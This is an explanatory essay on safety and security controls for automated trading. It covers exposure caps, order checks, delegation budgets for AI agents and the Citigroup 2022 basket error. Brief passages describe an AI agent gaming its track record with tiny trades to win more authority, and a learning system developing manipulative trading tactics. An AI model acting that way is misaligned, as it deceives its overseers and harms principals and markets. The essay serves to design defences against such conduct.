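A trader might simply type an extra zero. An employee who has bet privately on a fall in the share price might change the amount to be raised from $500,000 to $5 million. An outsider might tamper with the price data, so that the program receives a price of $5 instead of $50 and calculates that it must sell

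$500,000 ÷ $5 = 100,000 shares

Buyers would still pay something near $50, well above the program's limit price.

| Cause | Intent | What would detect it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding fault | None | Comparing shares sold with shares ordered | Checking the program's permission |
| Wrong requirement | None | Review by someone who knows when cash settles | Testing the code against its specification |
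| Typing error | None | A second person confirming the quantity | Testing the software |
| Insider's change to a setting | Private gain | A second person reviewing the change | Checking the insider's password |
| False price from outside | Gain or sabotage | Comparing the price with another source | Checking who sent the order |
| Any of these | Any | Comparing total sales with an independent cap | Small excesses below the cap |

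A single requirement covers every case. Shares sold plus shares in open sell orders must not exceed 12,000 unless a second person approves more. The extra 2,000 shares allow for a fall in the price, which would force the fund to sell more shares to raise the same cash. This cap limits the unwanted part of the sale to at most 2,000 shares, worth about $100,000, instead of 90,000 shares, worth $4.5 million.

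The cap works only if the original error cannot change it as well. A seemingly equivalent cap of $600,000 would fail if the firm's software valued the order at the false price, because 100,000 shares would then come to exactly $500,000 and go through. If the software calculated the cap from the quantity the trader typed, an extra zero would make both the order and the cap ten times larger. The insider must not have access to the cap setting either.

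Rushby gives an example of protection that was less independent than it looked. The release of certain weapons required many separate secret codes, and on paper the probability of an accidental authorisation was less than 2⁻⁴²⁹. But the designers had programmed the comparisons so that a single bit stuck at zero would have made every code pass, whatever its contents.

Wrong requirements need particular attention because tests against the specification will not reveal them. Rushby cites a study by Robyn Lutz of faults that engineers found while testing software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of 197 faults with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, only three were coding errors. The other 194 came from problems in the specifications of what the software should do and how its parts should connect. These teams worked under very strict procedures, so the proportions may differ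 at a trading firm, but the study gives good reason not to assume that correct code is enough.

Intent matters again once the cap has stopped the sale. The safety-island paper notes that one monitor can detect abuse of a shared resource whether a faulty application or an attacker caused it, though an attack may call for further countermeasures. The firm repairs the code if the cause was a coding fault, but if it was an insider, the firm has to withdraw that person's access, preserve the evidence and look for other changes. An insider who knows about the cap can also stay below 12,000 shares by adding 1,000 to every sale of 10,000, so the firm also needs to compare each sale with its purpose.

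### Why integrity usually matters more than secrecy

In the computer security tradition that Rushby describes, the main aim was to prevent unauthorised disclosure of information. *Integrity*, the protection of information and systems against unauthorised influence, received less attention.

Trading firms also need to keep secrets. If a rival learned of the pension fund's $500,000 sale and drove the price down by 1% beforehand, the fund would lose $5,000. But an order with a false quantity binds the fund as soon as someone accepts it. At the same 1%, the mistaken $5 million sale would cost the fund $50,000, plus any cost of buying back the 90,000 shares it meant to keep. A firm whose profits depend on a secret strategy might give secrecy more weight, but copying the strategy would not let anyone spend the firm's money, as changing its orders would.

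David Clark and David Wilson developed an influential model of commercial integrity in 1987. As Rushby describes it, the model relies on *well-formed transactions* and *separation of duties*. A well-formed transaction is a certified procedure that changes important data while preserving its integrity, and nobody may change the data in any other way. Separation of duties requires different people to authorise the different steps of a larger action. For example, the person who authorises a purchase should not choose the supplier.

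The pension fund's manager could use a well-formed transaction for changing the amount to be raised, which would compare the new figure with the fund's request and record who entered it. Separation of duties would require someone else to approve the change. Together these rules would make it much harder for the typing error or the insider's change to take effect. They might not catch the wrong requirement, because the people who certify a procedure can share the misunderstanding of the person who wrote it.

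Delegation makes Clark and Wilson's model harder to apply. They require a person to authorise the use of each certified procedure and to answer for it. A trading program may send tens of thousands of orders a day, and nobody can meaningfully authorise each one. People therefore have to exercise this control in advance, and separation of duties has to apply to setting up the program.

An older and simpler integrity model ranks programs and data by trustworthiness and lets a program read only data that ranks at least as high as itself. A trading program cannot follow this rule strictly, because it has to use prices that other people produce. To get the benefit of the rule, a firm needs to check the outside data before the program places an order, for example by comparing it with a second price source.

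### The confused deputy

The false price is related to a problem that the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988 as the *confused deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file for some of its output. One user chose the system's billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but it was in the same protected directory, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

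A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a purpose chosen by someone without that authority. The outsider who falsifies the price has no permission to sell the pension fund's shares, but the program does, so the outsider only needs to influence the price it uses. Checking the program's identity doesn't prevent this, because the order really does come from the program.

Hardy's preferred remedy was *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that both identify a resource and grant a right to use it. In his example, the compiler would write the output with a token the user supplied, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. A trading firm could similarly attach authority to each instruction. The program would then have a right to sell up to 12,000 of the fund's shares for this request, but no general power to sell them.

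That would reduce the damage but not solve the whole problem. The compiler could have distinguished the user's authority from its own, but a price carries no authority. It is information about the market, and the program can still act on a false price while staying within the limits of a valid instruction.

### Where safety and security conflict

A measure that improves safety can weaken security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* gives as examples remote diagnostic connections, emergency maintenance passwords and software update channels, which help engineers deal with faults but can also let attackers in. Rushby makes a related point about fire suppression systems, which reduce one hazard but may create another because they can go off when there is no fire.

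Safety and security place conflicting requirements on an emergency stop for a trading program. Staff should be able to use it quickly, without having to prove what has gone wrong, but the firm also wants to restrict who can use it, because stopping a program can do harm, especially if an insider picks the worst moment. Suppose a firm has sold 100,000 shares to a customer and its program is buying them for delivery. If an insider stops the program halfway, the firm still needs 50,000 shares, and every $1 rise in the price costs it $50,000.

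Requiring two people to approve a stop would make this sabotage harder, but it would also delay the stop in an accident. At Knight's average pace, each minute spent looking for a second person would have added about $148 million of unwanted positions. When a system can trade that fast, a late stop will often be more dangerous than a malicious one, but a firm that depends on continuous trading has to compare the two risks for itself.

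One way malicious intrusion affects safety, according to Ladkin, is by preventing a protective function from working. A firm that has analysed its emergency stop only for accidental failure might test the button every month but overlook the possibility that someone could deliberately disconnect it.

Software changes produce another conflict. A firm that discovers a security hole wants to close it at once, before someone exploits it, but the Knight accident is a reason to test the repair thoroughly and check the installation first. The firm can avoid this conflict by suspending the program's trading until the repair is ready, if it can tolerate the delay, but an attacker may then be able to interrupt trading merely by revealing a weakness.

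Rushby sees a more general tension between secrecy and safety in how designers divide up resources. Strict secrecy favours fixed allocations, because one process could otherwise signal to another by changing how much it uses. Fixed allocations leave less slack, which can make accidents more likely. This need not be a serious problem for a trading firm, since Rushby accepts that designers who are not worried about such hidden signals can avoid the full drawback. A firm can give each program a fixed limit to contain faults and still let an authorised person move unused capacity between programs.

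### Do human traders present the same problem?

The argument for limits also applies to people. A trader with an order screen has delegated authority, and she can commit her employer's money by mistake or dishonestly. A trader's typing error was one of the causes of the oversized sale. Checking a trader's identity and permission will not stop her from placing a ruinous order.

Automation makes the limits more urgent. A person who enters an order every ten seconds will send 270 in 45 minutes. Knight's router produced more than 4 million executions in the same time. A person may also pause at an unusual quantity, but a program will do so only if someone has written a rule for it.

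*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that the harm in prominent accidents often came from failures that ran automatically without enough controls, rather than from model inaccuracy itself. These accidents are a poor sample of program errors, so they cannot establish how often this happens, but they show why comparing the error rates of people and programs is not enough to compare their risks. If a program makes a tenth as many mistakes as a trader, but each one costs a hundred times as much before anyone stops it, the program's expected loss is ten times as large.

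### Is a financial loss a safety matter?

Many people reserve the word *safety* for physical harm. Chris Johnson's notes on terminology include both Neil Storey's definition, which concerns danger to human life or the environment, and Leveson's, which is "freedom from accidents or losses". Gleirscher and Kugele concentrate on physical harm, and the University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, associates financial loss with security. But Rushby's account of safety engineering includes property damage or loss among the harms to prevent. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also argues for looking beyond injury and death, and allows that in some fields safety may cover even indirect harm to property.

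An accidental trading loss is a safety matter under the broader definitions of safety. Someone who prefers a narrower definition can still use safety methods, because a hazard analysis can work backwards from any harm the analyst wants to avoid. Rushby says engineers can apply this approach to security by treating the unauthorised disclosure of information as the harm.

Researchers have already applied ideas about safety to finance. *Computer trading and systemic risk* (Bloomfield and Wetherilt, 2012), a review for the British government, examined the subject from a nuclear perspective. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) drew on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, according to which systems with complex interactions and little slack are especially prone to accidents.

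The objection has more force when a firm decides how much to spend on protection. Gleirscher and Kugele explain that British safety regulation counts a system as safe when reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. That demanding standard makes sense when lives are at stake. A firm that risks only its own money can reasonably stop earlier, when another dollar of protection would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. The pension fund's manager is in a different position, because the money belongs to people who did not choose the program and may be unable to replace what it loses.

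## Setting the limits of a system's authority

The 12,000-share cap on the pension fund's sale covers one sale for one purpose. A program that trades every day needs limits on everything it may do, and someone has to derive them from the mandate. The mandate might be to sell "gradually, without disturbing the market", but a computer can't check an order against those words. A person has to turn "gradually" into a number of shares per hour, and "without disturbing the market" into a limit such as 10% of trading volume.

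### Turning a mandate into tests

*Delegation envelope* is the term that *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a paper on AI agents, uses for the actions a system may take without asking. An action *a* is inside the envelope if it passes four tests:

σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)

The tests concern meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional rules. The pension fund's program might check that a sale fits its purpose, that the price data is recent, that a second person has approved the settings and that the fund's rules allow the venue. The system can act alone within the limits of its authority, but it must ask for approval at the boundary and either refer the action to someone or do nothing beyond it.

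Most trading limits are narrower tests, each aimed at a particular harm.

| Limit | What the program tests | Harm it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and venues | Whether both are on a permitted list | Holding assets the principal cannot value or sell |
| Order size | Shares or value of one order | A mistyped or miscalculated quantity |
| Price range | Distance from a reference price | Buying far too high or selling far too low |
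| Message rate | Orders, changes and cancellations per second | Overloaded systems, and errors that grow too fast |
| Repeated executions | Times a strategy has traded and re-entered the market unaided | A loop |
| Net exposure | Longs minus shorts, allowing for open orders | Loss when the whole market moves |
| Gross exposure | Longs plus shorts plus open orders | Loss when holdings move in different directions |
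| Loss | Money lost since a set time | A strategy that keeps losing |
| Hours | Time of day | Trading when nobody is watching |
| Expiry | Date on which the authority ends | A forgotten program that still trades |

FIA recommends blocking every order in an instrument that has no size limit. Otherwise, adding a new share to the permitted list would let the program trade it without any limit on size. FIA also says that a limit on message rate should never block cancellations, because firms often reduce their risk by cancelling orders.

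The law requires some of these limits. Under the Market Access Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an American broker must have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed a total credit or capital threshold for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders outside set ranges of price or size. The rule lets the broker choose the figures and requires only that they be "appropriate". The European rules that ESMA supervises add limits on messages and on repeated automated executions.

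### How small orders reach a large total

Suppose a program may send orders of up to $1 million each, at up to 20 a second. If a fault makes it buy at full speed, after a minute it will have sent orders worth

$1 million × 20 × 60 = $1.2 billion

and each of them was within the limits on size and rate. A $50 million cap on exposure would stop the program after

$50 million ÷ ($1 million × 20 per second) = 2.5 seconds

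The cap blocks the program's 51st order if the firm counts each order when the program sends it. If the firm counts an order only after the trade is confirmed, and confirmation takes half a second, the program sends another ten orders in the meantime and exposure reaches $60 million.

If the firm runs ten such strategies, each with its own $50 million cap, one faulty strategy can still reach only $50 million, but ten using the same false price can reach $500 million together in the same 2.5 seconds. The firm therefore also needs a total cap, which at $150 million would stop all ten after 0.75 seconds. The total should be gross, because offsetting long positions against short ones would have hidden almost all of the positions that Knight's router built up.

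Firms also have to decide when the running total counted against a limit resets. Matrix Executions (2022), an American broker, describes a daily limit that adds up the absolute values of a customer's orders and positions, including open orders, and resets overnight. If a $50 million limit of this kind left out positions from earlier days, a program that bought every day and never sold could hold $250 million after five trading days. FIA regards an intraday position limit as a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading and wants firms to combine it with post-trade checks.

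An exposure cap restricts how much a firm can lose from a given price move, whereas a loss limit takes effect only after the firm has lost money. If a firm buys $50 million of shares and sets a loss limit of $1 million, its program stops buying once the price has fallen by 2%. But the firm still owns the shares, and if the price opens the next morning 10% below what it paid, it has lost $5 million.

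### Calibrating limits

A firm can work out an exposure cap from its capital by deciding how much it could afford to lose and how large a price move to plan for:

exposure cap = affordable loss ÷ price move

If a firm can afford to lose $5 million and plans for a 10% move, the cap is $50 million. The firm should then compare this cap with the program's normal activity. A program that needs $30 million on its busiest days has room to spare. If it needs $70 million, the firm has to trade on a smaller scale or openly accept a possible loss of $7 million. If the firm just raised the cap until the program stopped hitting it, the program's trading volume would determine how much the firm could lose.

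Merrill Lynch set trading limits that were too loose to prevent market disruptions. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the broker allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so an order for two months' normal volume would have passed. Limits for some other strategies were as high as 25 million shares, which Merrill Lynch cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. The SEC found that the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

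Senior managers of Merrill Lynch's business units chose many of the firm's thresholds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. These managers had an interest in letting their own orders through. FIA recommends that, where possible, authorised staff independent of trading manage the process for setting position limits.

A tighter limit on order size would not have solved every problem at Merrill Lynch. Near the end of a trading day in May 2013, a trader there worried that part of an order for 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum was stuck, entered another for 150,000, and told an algorithm to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent in the last second of trading, according to *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch*. The original order was about 12% of the stock's average daily volume, which might be reasonable to sell over a day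 but was far too much for the time remaining.

A price limit would have been more useful. According to the exchanges' account, all trades at or below $87.56 were later cancelled, so a floor about 3% under the starting price of $90.24 would have prevented nearly all of them. The floor would have to be fixed, however, because if the program recalculated it from the latest trade, each sale could lower it further, and about 300 successive falls of 3% would take the price to one cent.

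Limits that are too tight also cost money, especially when they block a *hedge*, a trade meant to offset the risk of another. Suppose a firm has bought $40 million of shares from a customer and wants to sell $40 million of similar shares short to protect itself against a general fall in the market. A $50 million cap on gross exposure allows only $10 million of the hedge. If the market then falls by 5%, the firm loses about $1.5 million on the other $30 million. Exempting hedges from the cap solves this problem, but the firm then needs a reliable test of whether a trade is a hedge, because a faulty program could label any trade a hedge.

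Price limits can become too tight without anyone changing them. FIA notes that an exchange's price bands may stop reflecting the market in stressed conditions or in thinly traded products, and recommends recalculating them often. Frequent recalculation is hard to reconcile with the fixed floor that would have helped with Anadarko. A firm might let the reference price move with the market over minutes but not within a second.

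The cost of a tight limit can justify loosening it. Suppose the $50 million cap blocks useful trades ten times a year, at an average cost of $20,000. Doubling the cap would save $200,000 a year. If the chance of a runaway program meeting a 10% price move is 1% a year, the extra $50 million of exposure adds an expected loss of

1% × 10% × $50 million = $50,000

so the higher cap looks worthwhile. But a firm that could not survive a $10 million loss should keep the lower one, whatever the averages suggest.

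### Passing authority to other programs

A trading program may hand part of its task to other programs, for example one for each venue. Authority can shrink along such a chain but cannot grow, according to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026). When several parties impose hard limits, a program may do only what all of them allow:

allowed actions = B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ Bₙ

Each B is the set of actions that one party permits, and ∩ means the actions common to both sets. If the pension fund permits venues A, B and C and the broker permits B, C and D, the program may use B and C. If the fund forbids sales below $48 and the asset manager forbids them below $49, the floor is $49. The paper warns against silently averaging conflicting limits, since a floor of $48.50 would break the manager's rule. If the parties have no permitted action in common, the program has to ask.

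Any number of programs can obey the same price floor, so a parent program can simply copy it to the others. Copying a total is a mistake. If a program with a $50 million exposure cap starts four others and gives each of them a $50 million cap, they can reach $200 million without any of them breaking its limit. The parent has to divide the total instead:

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≤ $50 million

*Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what AI agents consume, suggests dividing a budget equally, in proportion to the difficulty of each task, or by negotiation, typically after setting aside a reserve of 10–15%. With a 10% reserve, four equal shares come to

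($50 million − $5 million) ÷ 4 = $11.25 million

When an agent finishes, its unused share goes back to a common pool.

The same rule works through any number of levels. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every parent's own use plus its children's budgets fits within the parent's budget, the whole tree stays within the budget at the top. The proof starts with the programs that have no children, each of which stays within its own budget. If each child's branch stays within that child's budget, the parent's branch must stay within the parent's, and this step is repeated up the tree to the top.

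These papers deal with computing resources, which do not change once an agent has used them, but a trading program's exposure changes with market prices. If one of the four programs has sold $11.25 million of shares short and the price rises by 20%, its exposure grows to $13.5 million even if it places no more orders. The firm therefore has to keep revaluing positions, and the reserve gives it some room when prices move.

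Lost messages can also give a child too large an allowance, even when the parent has divided the budget correctly. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that a budget should not be represented as an ordinary number, because any program can copy one. If the parent sends a child an allowance of $11.25 million, receives no reply and sends it again, a child that adds the two amounts will have $22.5 million. Giving each transfer a unique number lets the child ignore the repeat. If a child crashes, the parent should find out what happened to the orders already sent before it gives the child's whole allowance to a replacement.

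### A ceiling on actions without approval

An ordinary order cap rejects whatever exceeds it. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose sending the excess to a person instead. Under their *bounded action authority*, a system *s* may take an action *a* on its own only if

v(a) ≤ κ(s)

where v(a) is the size of the action's consequence, usually in money, and κ(s) is the system's ceiling. Because many small actions can add up, they also limit the total over a recent period of length Δ:

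sum of v(a) for all actions from t − Δ to t ≤ K(s)

If the system breaches this total, it may take no further action on its own until someone has reviewed it.

The ceiling does not depend on how confident the system is. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that an agent can confidently misread a customer's request, in which case a confidence test would not help. They want people outside the development team to set the ceiling, and to set it lower for an agent that acts directly than for one that drafts actions for a person to confirm.

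This proposal is for agents that deal with customers, for instance by granting refunds or changing credit limits, and Aldridge and Krawciw do not test it. Applying it to trading takes some care because the value of an order is a poor measure of its consequences. A $1 million order might hardly affect the price of a large company's shares but overwhelm the market for a small company's shares. The firm could use an estimate of the likely loss instead, but a false price could distort that too.

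A program needs an exposure cap as well as a limit on its rolling total. With K at $50 million a minute, it could trade up to $19.5 billion in a six-and-a-half-hour day and build up a huge position. The proposal suits trading only if orders above the ceiling are rare, because a person must approve each one. At 20 orders a second, if 1% exceed the ceiling, that person receives 12 requests a minute and has five seconds for each.

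### Authority that depends on current evidence

A firm sets its limits from tests and experience, which may stop being relevant. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes reducing a system's authority when this happens, and distinguishes evidence that is *valid* from evidence that is *applicable*. Suppose a firm tested a program in markets where prices moved by less than 2% a day. On a day when they move by 6%, the test results are still valid but no longer a good guide to what the program will do.

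Only evidence that is both valid and applicable counts. Shajari defines the system's effective authority at a given time as

A_eff = F(A, X, E*, C, P), with A_eff ⪯ A

Here A is the ceiling set by the principal, X the current state of the system and its surroundings, E* the evidence that counts, C the claims it supports (such as "this strategy is safe to run unattended") and P the principal's policy on risk. The function F stands for whatever procedure turns these into limits. The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". When prices become too volatile for the evidence to apply, the policy might lower the position limit, require approval for each order or restrict the program to giving advice. Authority can increase again once the evidence applies, but it can never exceed the ceiling.

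Shajari built a prototype with trading rules and tested it against a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and it rejected orders that it had approved under limits no longer in force. The tests show that software can carry out the procedure in one setting, but not that it would reduce losses in a real market. Shajari does not claim that the procedure would prevent harmful behaviour generally. The method also works only if someone has recorded which evidence relies on which conditions. Shajari leaves open how to detect unknown changes.

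Raising a system's authority because of its good record is also risky because the system may be able to manufacture that record. A program whose limit rises after 100 trades without a breach could make 100 tiny trades. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which Shajari identifies as the closest earlier work, therefore treats only the fixed ceiling as protection against an adversary. Below the ceiling, evidence is used to raise or lower the system's authority so that it doesn't receive more than it can handle reliably. The principal should therefore choose a ceiling that would be tolerable even if the system reached it undeservedly.

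Suddenly lowering a program's limit can recreate the problem of the blocked hedge. If a program holds $40 million of shares when its limit drops from $50 million to $20 million, it is already over the new limit. The program must still be allowed to sell, or the firm will be unable to shrink the position as it intended.

### Goals stated in words

Some mandates are hard to express as numbers. The Mondaq commentary describes a hypothetical executive who tells an agent to manage her exposure to her employer "prudently", taking account of her tax position, her need for cash and the rest of her portfolio. She could add that employer shares must stay below 25% of the portfolio, that she needs at least £20,000 in cash and that the agent may sell only once a month. An agent could follow all three rules and still manage her money badly. For example, if it sells on 5 April, the last day of the British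 tax year, instead of 6 April, her tax bill can fall due a year earlier.

*Toward a Science of Intent* accepts that a system often has to infer from language whether an action fits the mandate, and so can be only partly sure. It proposes that the system act alone only if

probability that all four tests hold ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and the required probability α never falls as severity rises. The executive might accept 95% for a £1,000 sale and demand 99.9% for one of £100,000. At 99%, even perfectly accurate estimates would allow about ten mistakes in 1,000 borderline cases. The estimates may be much worse than that, so an agent with a mandate in words still needs fixed limits on the size and total of its trades.

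### Unlawful trades within every limit

The Mondaq commentary gives another example, in which an agent decides to sell £100,000 of shares in its owner's employer. The sale makes economic sense, but the owner has inside information, and Britain's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits dealing on it. The same order could be lawful if it came from an employee without that information, so checking the order's size and price cannot determine whether the sale is legal.

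The executive who moved £200,000 of cash out of her monitored portfolio is a similarly difficult case. If she moved it for an unrelated reason, the resulting share sale is not in itself insider dealing. But if she had learned that next week's results would be poor and moved the cash to trigger the sale, she may have used inside information, even though the agent followed its existing rule. Whether an order is market manipulation can also depend on its purpose, and a system that learns may develop manipulative tactics that nobody asked for.

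Other legal restrictions are easy to test. According to the SEC's explanation of the Market Access Rule, published on GovInfo, a broker's controls must be designed to block orders in anything the broker or customer is restricted from trading. A program can also check the date against a *closed period*, a time before a company announces its results when senior managers generally may not deal in its shares. In 2024 the FCA fined a former Wizz Air executive, András Sebők, £123,500 for breaches that included trading in closed periods. No AI was involved, but a date check can stop an agent from making the same kind of trade. A trade that uses inside information is still unlawful, even if it passes that check or the company clears it.

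A mandate can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent may read. A finance director's AI assistant at work may have access to board papers and forecasts, which should not reach the agent that manages her investments. The Mondaq commentary warns that two separate AI products are not enough if they share memory, credentials or stored data. Even if the systems are fully separate, the director herself has inside knowledge. If she can change or withdraw the agent's instruction at any time, she can use that knowledge to influence the trades, so the mandate may also have to restrict her power to alter the instruction.

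## Checking each order before it reaches the market

A limit only protects the principal if software checks each order against it and can reject orders that breach it. The check must happen before the order reaches the market, because a filled order commits the principal to the trade. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to apply to every order with the correct numbers while other orders are arriving.

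### The check as an algorithm

A check on total exposure needs three figures. F is the value of positions from filled orders, R is the value of orders sent but not yet filled, and C is the cap on the two together. When a new order arrives, the software follows these steps:

1. Read the order's account, instrument, side, quantity and price.
2. Reject the order if the instrument is not on the permitted list, if the price or quantity is out of bounds, or if the program has sent too many messages in the last second.
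3. Calculate the order's value, v = quantity × price.
4. Reject the order if F + R + v > C.
5. Otherwise, reserve the amount by adding v to R.
6. Log the order, the figures used and the result.
7. Release the order.

Suppose a firm's positions and open orders are capped at a combined $50 million, and it has $15 million in positions and $10 million in open orders. An order for 400,000 shares at $50 is worth $20 million, which brings the total to $45 million, so it passes. If another order for $10 million arrives while the total is still $45 million, the software rejects it because it would bring the total to $55 million. The software also logs each rejected order with the reason.

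The tests in step 2 catch errors that the exposure test cannot. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so an exposure test would treat them the same, but a price test would reject the second.

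When an order fills, its value moves from the total for open orders (R) to the total for filled orders (F). When the firm cancels an order, it should subtract the value from R only after the venue confirms the cancellation. If a firm with a $50 million cap subtracts a $30 million order as soon as it asks to cancel it, the firm can release a new $40 million order while the old one can still trade. If both fill, the firm has $70 million of exposure.

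One respondent to the SEC's consultation wanted brokers to count only executed orders. The SEC refused, because a program can build up exposure very quickly just by entering orders. However, it allowed a discount for strategies whose orders seldom fill, as long as the broker keeps checking the model behind the discount. A firm with $500 million of open orders, of which 5% usually fill, might count only $25 million. But if prices fall suddenly, sellers may accept all of its buy orders at once, even when the model has been accurate on calm days.

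Duplicate orders are also hard to define. The pension fund's program deliberately sends a nearly identical order every five minutes. The SEC suggests that brokers consider each customer's trading patterns and order history when they set the test for duplicates. For the fund, the broker might reject a second identical order that arrives within a minute of the first.

### Testing and reserving in one step

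Steps 4 and 5 are safe only if nothing can happen between them. Suppose a firm with no exposure and a $50 million cap receives two $30 million orders at almost the same moment, and its software checks them in parallel.

| Moment | Check on the first order | Check on the second order | Amount reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads exposure of $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Reads exposure of $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $30 million is under the cap, so it reserves | | $30 million |
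| 4 | | $30 million is under the cap, so it reserves | $60 million |

Both checks added correctly, but the firm is $10 million over its cap. To prevent this, the software must make the test and the reservation *atomic*, meaning that no other check can read or change the total until both are finished. The second check then reads $30 million, calculates that the order would bring the total to $60 million, and rejects the order.

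With atomic reservation, the firm can prove that the cap holds for any sequence of orders. F + R starts within C, and the software adds a new order to R only if the sum stays within C. A fill moves value from R to F, and a cancellation reduces R. None of these steps can take the total above the cap. The proof assumes that no fill costs more than the amount reserved for it, which a limit price guarantees for a purchase. If an order has no limit price, the firm should reserve more than it expects to pay. The proof also doesn't cover later changes in the value of a position, so the firm has to revalue F as prices move.

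Because each check must be atomic, orders have to queue. If each check takes 10 microseconds, one queue can handle 100,000 orders a second, which is plenty for most firms but may not be enough for the fastest. A firm can avoid a shared queue by dividing the cap in advance. The SEC describes a broker that gives a customer a $1 million credit limit and access to five venues. The broker may set a separate limit of $200,000 at each venue, but it may not raise the limit at one venue to make up for an unused limit at another. The total then stays within $1 million without any communication between venues, but the broker will refuse a $300,000 order to a single venue even if the customer has not traded all day.

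The reservations also have to survive a crash. If the checking software restarts with R at zero while $30 million of orders are still open, it will let through another $50 million. It should get a list of open orders from each venue before it releases anything new.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker tried to sell $58 million of European shares and created orders to sell $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe how the firm's checks dealt with them. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.)

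The trader wanted to offset part of a client's trade in futures on a world share index. The tool Citigroup's traders could use to build a basket of stocks for this was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. It had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for value, and each unit was worth about $7,684. This created a basket of 349 stocks, about 7,650 times as large as intended.

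| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Blocked on reaching the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup used *hard blocks*, which a trader could not override, and *soft blocks*, which a trader could. The hard blocks stopped any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth

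$444 billion ÷ 349 ≈ $1.27 billion

so most of them passed. London had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, and according to the FCA it would have cancelled the whole basket. London added the same limit eleven days later. Even this is a loose limit for a $58 million trade, since an order 50 times too large would come to $2.9 billion and pass.

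The system listed 711 warnings in one window, 65 of them for hard blocks, and showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The most relevant warning, for a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list. It did not give the basket's value because a price feed had failed. Instead it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found," where "Wave notional" meant the basket's total value. The window had a button to override all the soft warnings together, and the trader clicked it.

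The failed feed also undermined the trader's own check. Without a price for the index, the system used −1, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields displayed the correct value, but the trader clicked "OK" in a final window to confirm orders worth about $196 billion.

An algorithm then began to sell the shares in small pieces, which probably limited the damage more than any warning did. Within the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4%. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelled the orders by 9:10:30, about 14 minutes after the algorithm started. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million. After discounts for settling, the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), the barristers'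 chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

Citigroup's warnings were easy to miss because the system showed hundreds of them together, though they varied widely in importance, and let the trader dismiss them with one click. A better design would have shown the basket's total value on a single line, blocked the basket if it could not calculate that value, and required a second person to approve an exception.

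### The checking point as a reference monitor

Computer security has long had a standard for such mechanisms, the *reference monitor*, which mediates every access, cannot be bypassed or altered, and is simple enough to verify. A trading firm's order check must likewise be complete, tamper-proof and correct, and Citigroup's fell short on all three.

A check is complete if every order passes through it. Citigroup's London system had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only if they went straight to a venue or an outside broker. Orders sent through the firm's execution algorithms, like the basket of 2 May, did not pass through it. The FCA found that this block, too, would have cancelled the entire basket had it applied. Changes to existing orders may also escape a check. If a program can send an order for 1,000 shares and then raise it to 100,000 without a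 new check, it can bypass the size limit. The surest way to make a check complete is to give the exchange credentials only to the gateway that performs it, so that no other program can reach the market.

To be tamper-proof, the check must keep its limits and running totals out of reach of the programs and people it constrains. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made 985 changes, about 70 a month, to a control on maximum value without the approval that the firm's policy required. Some of the changes may well have been sensible, but a limit cannot constrain traders who are able to change it themselves. The SEC expects brokers to vet everyone who can use the trading systems, confirm their identity when they connect and keep the equipment physically secure.

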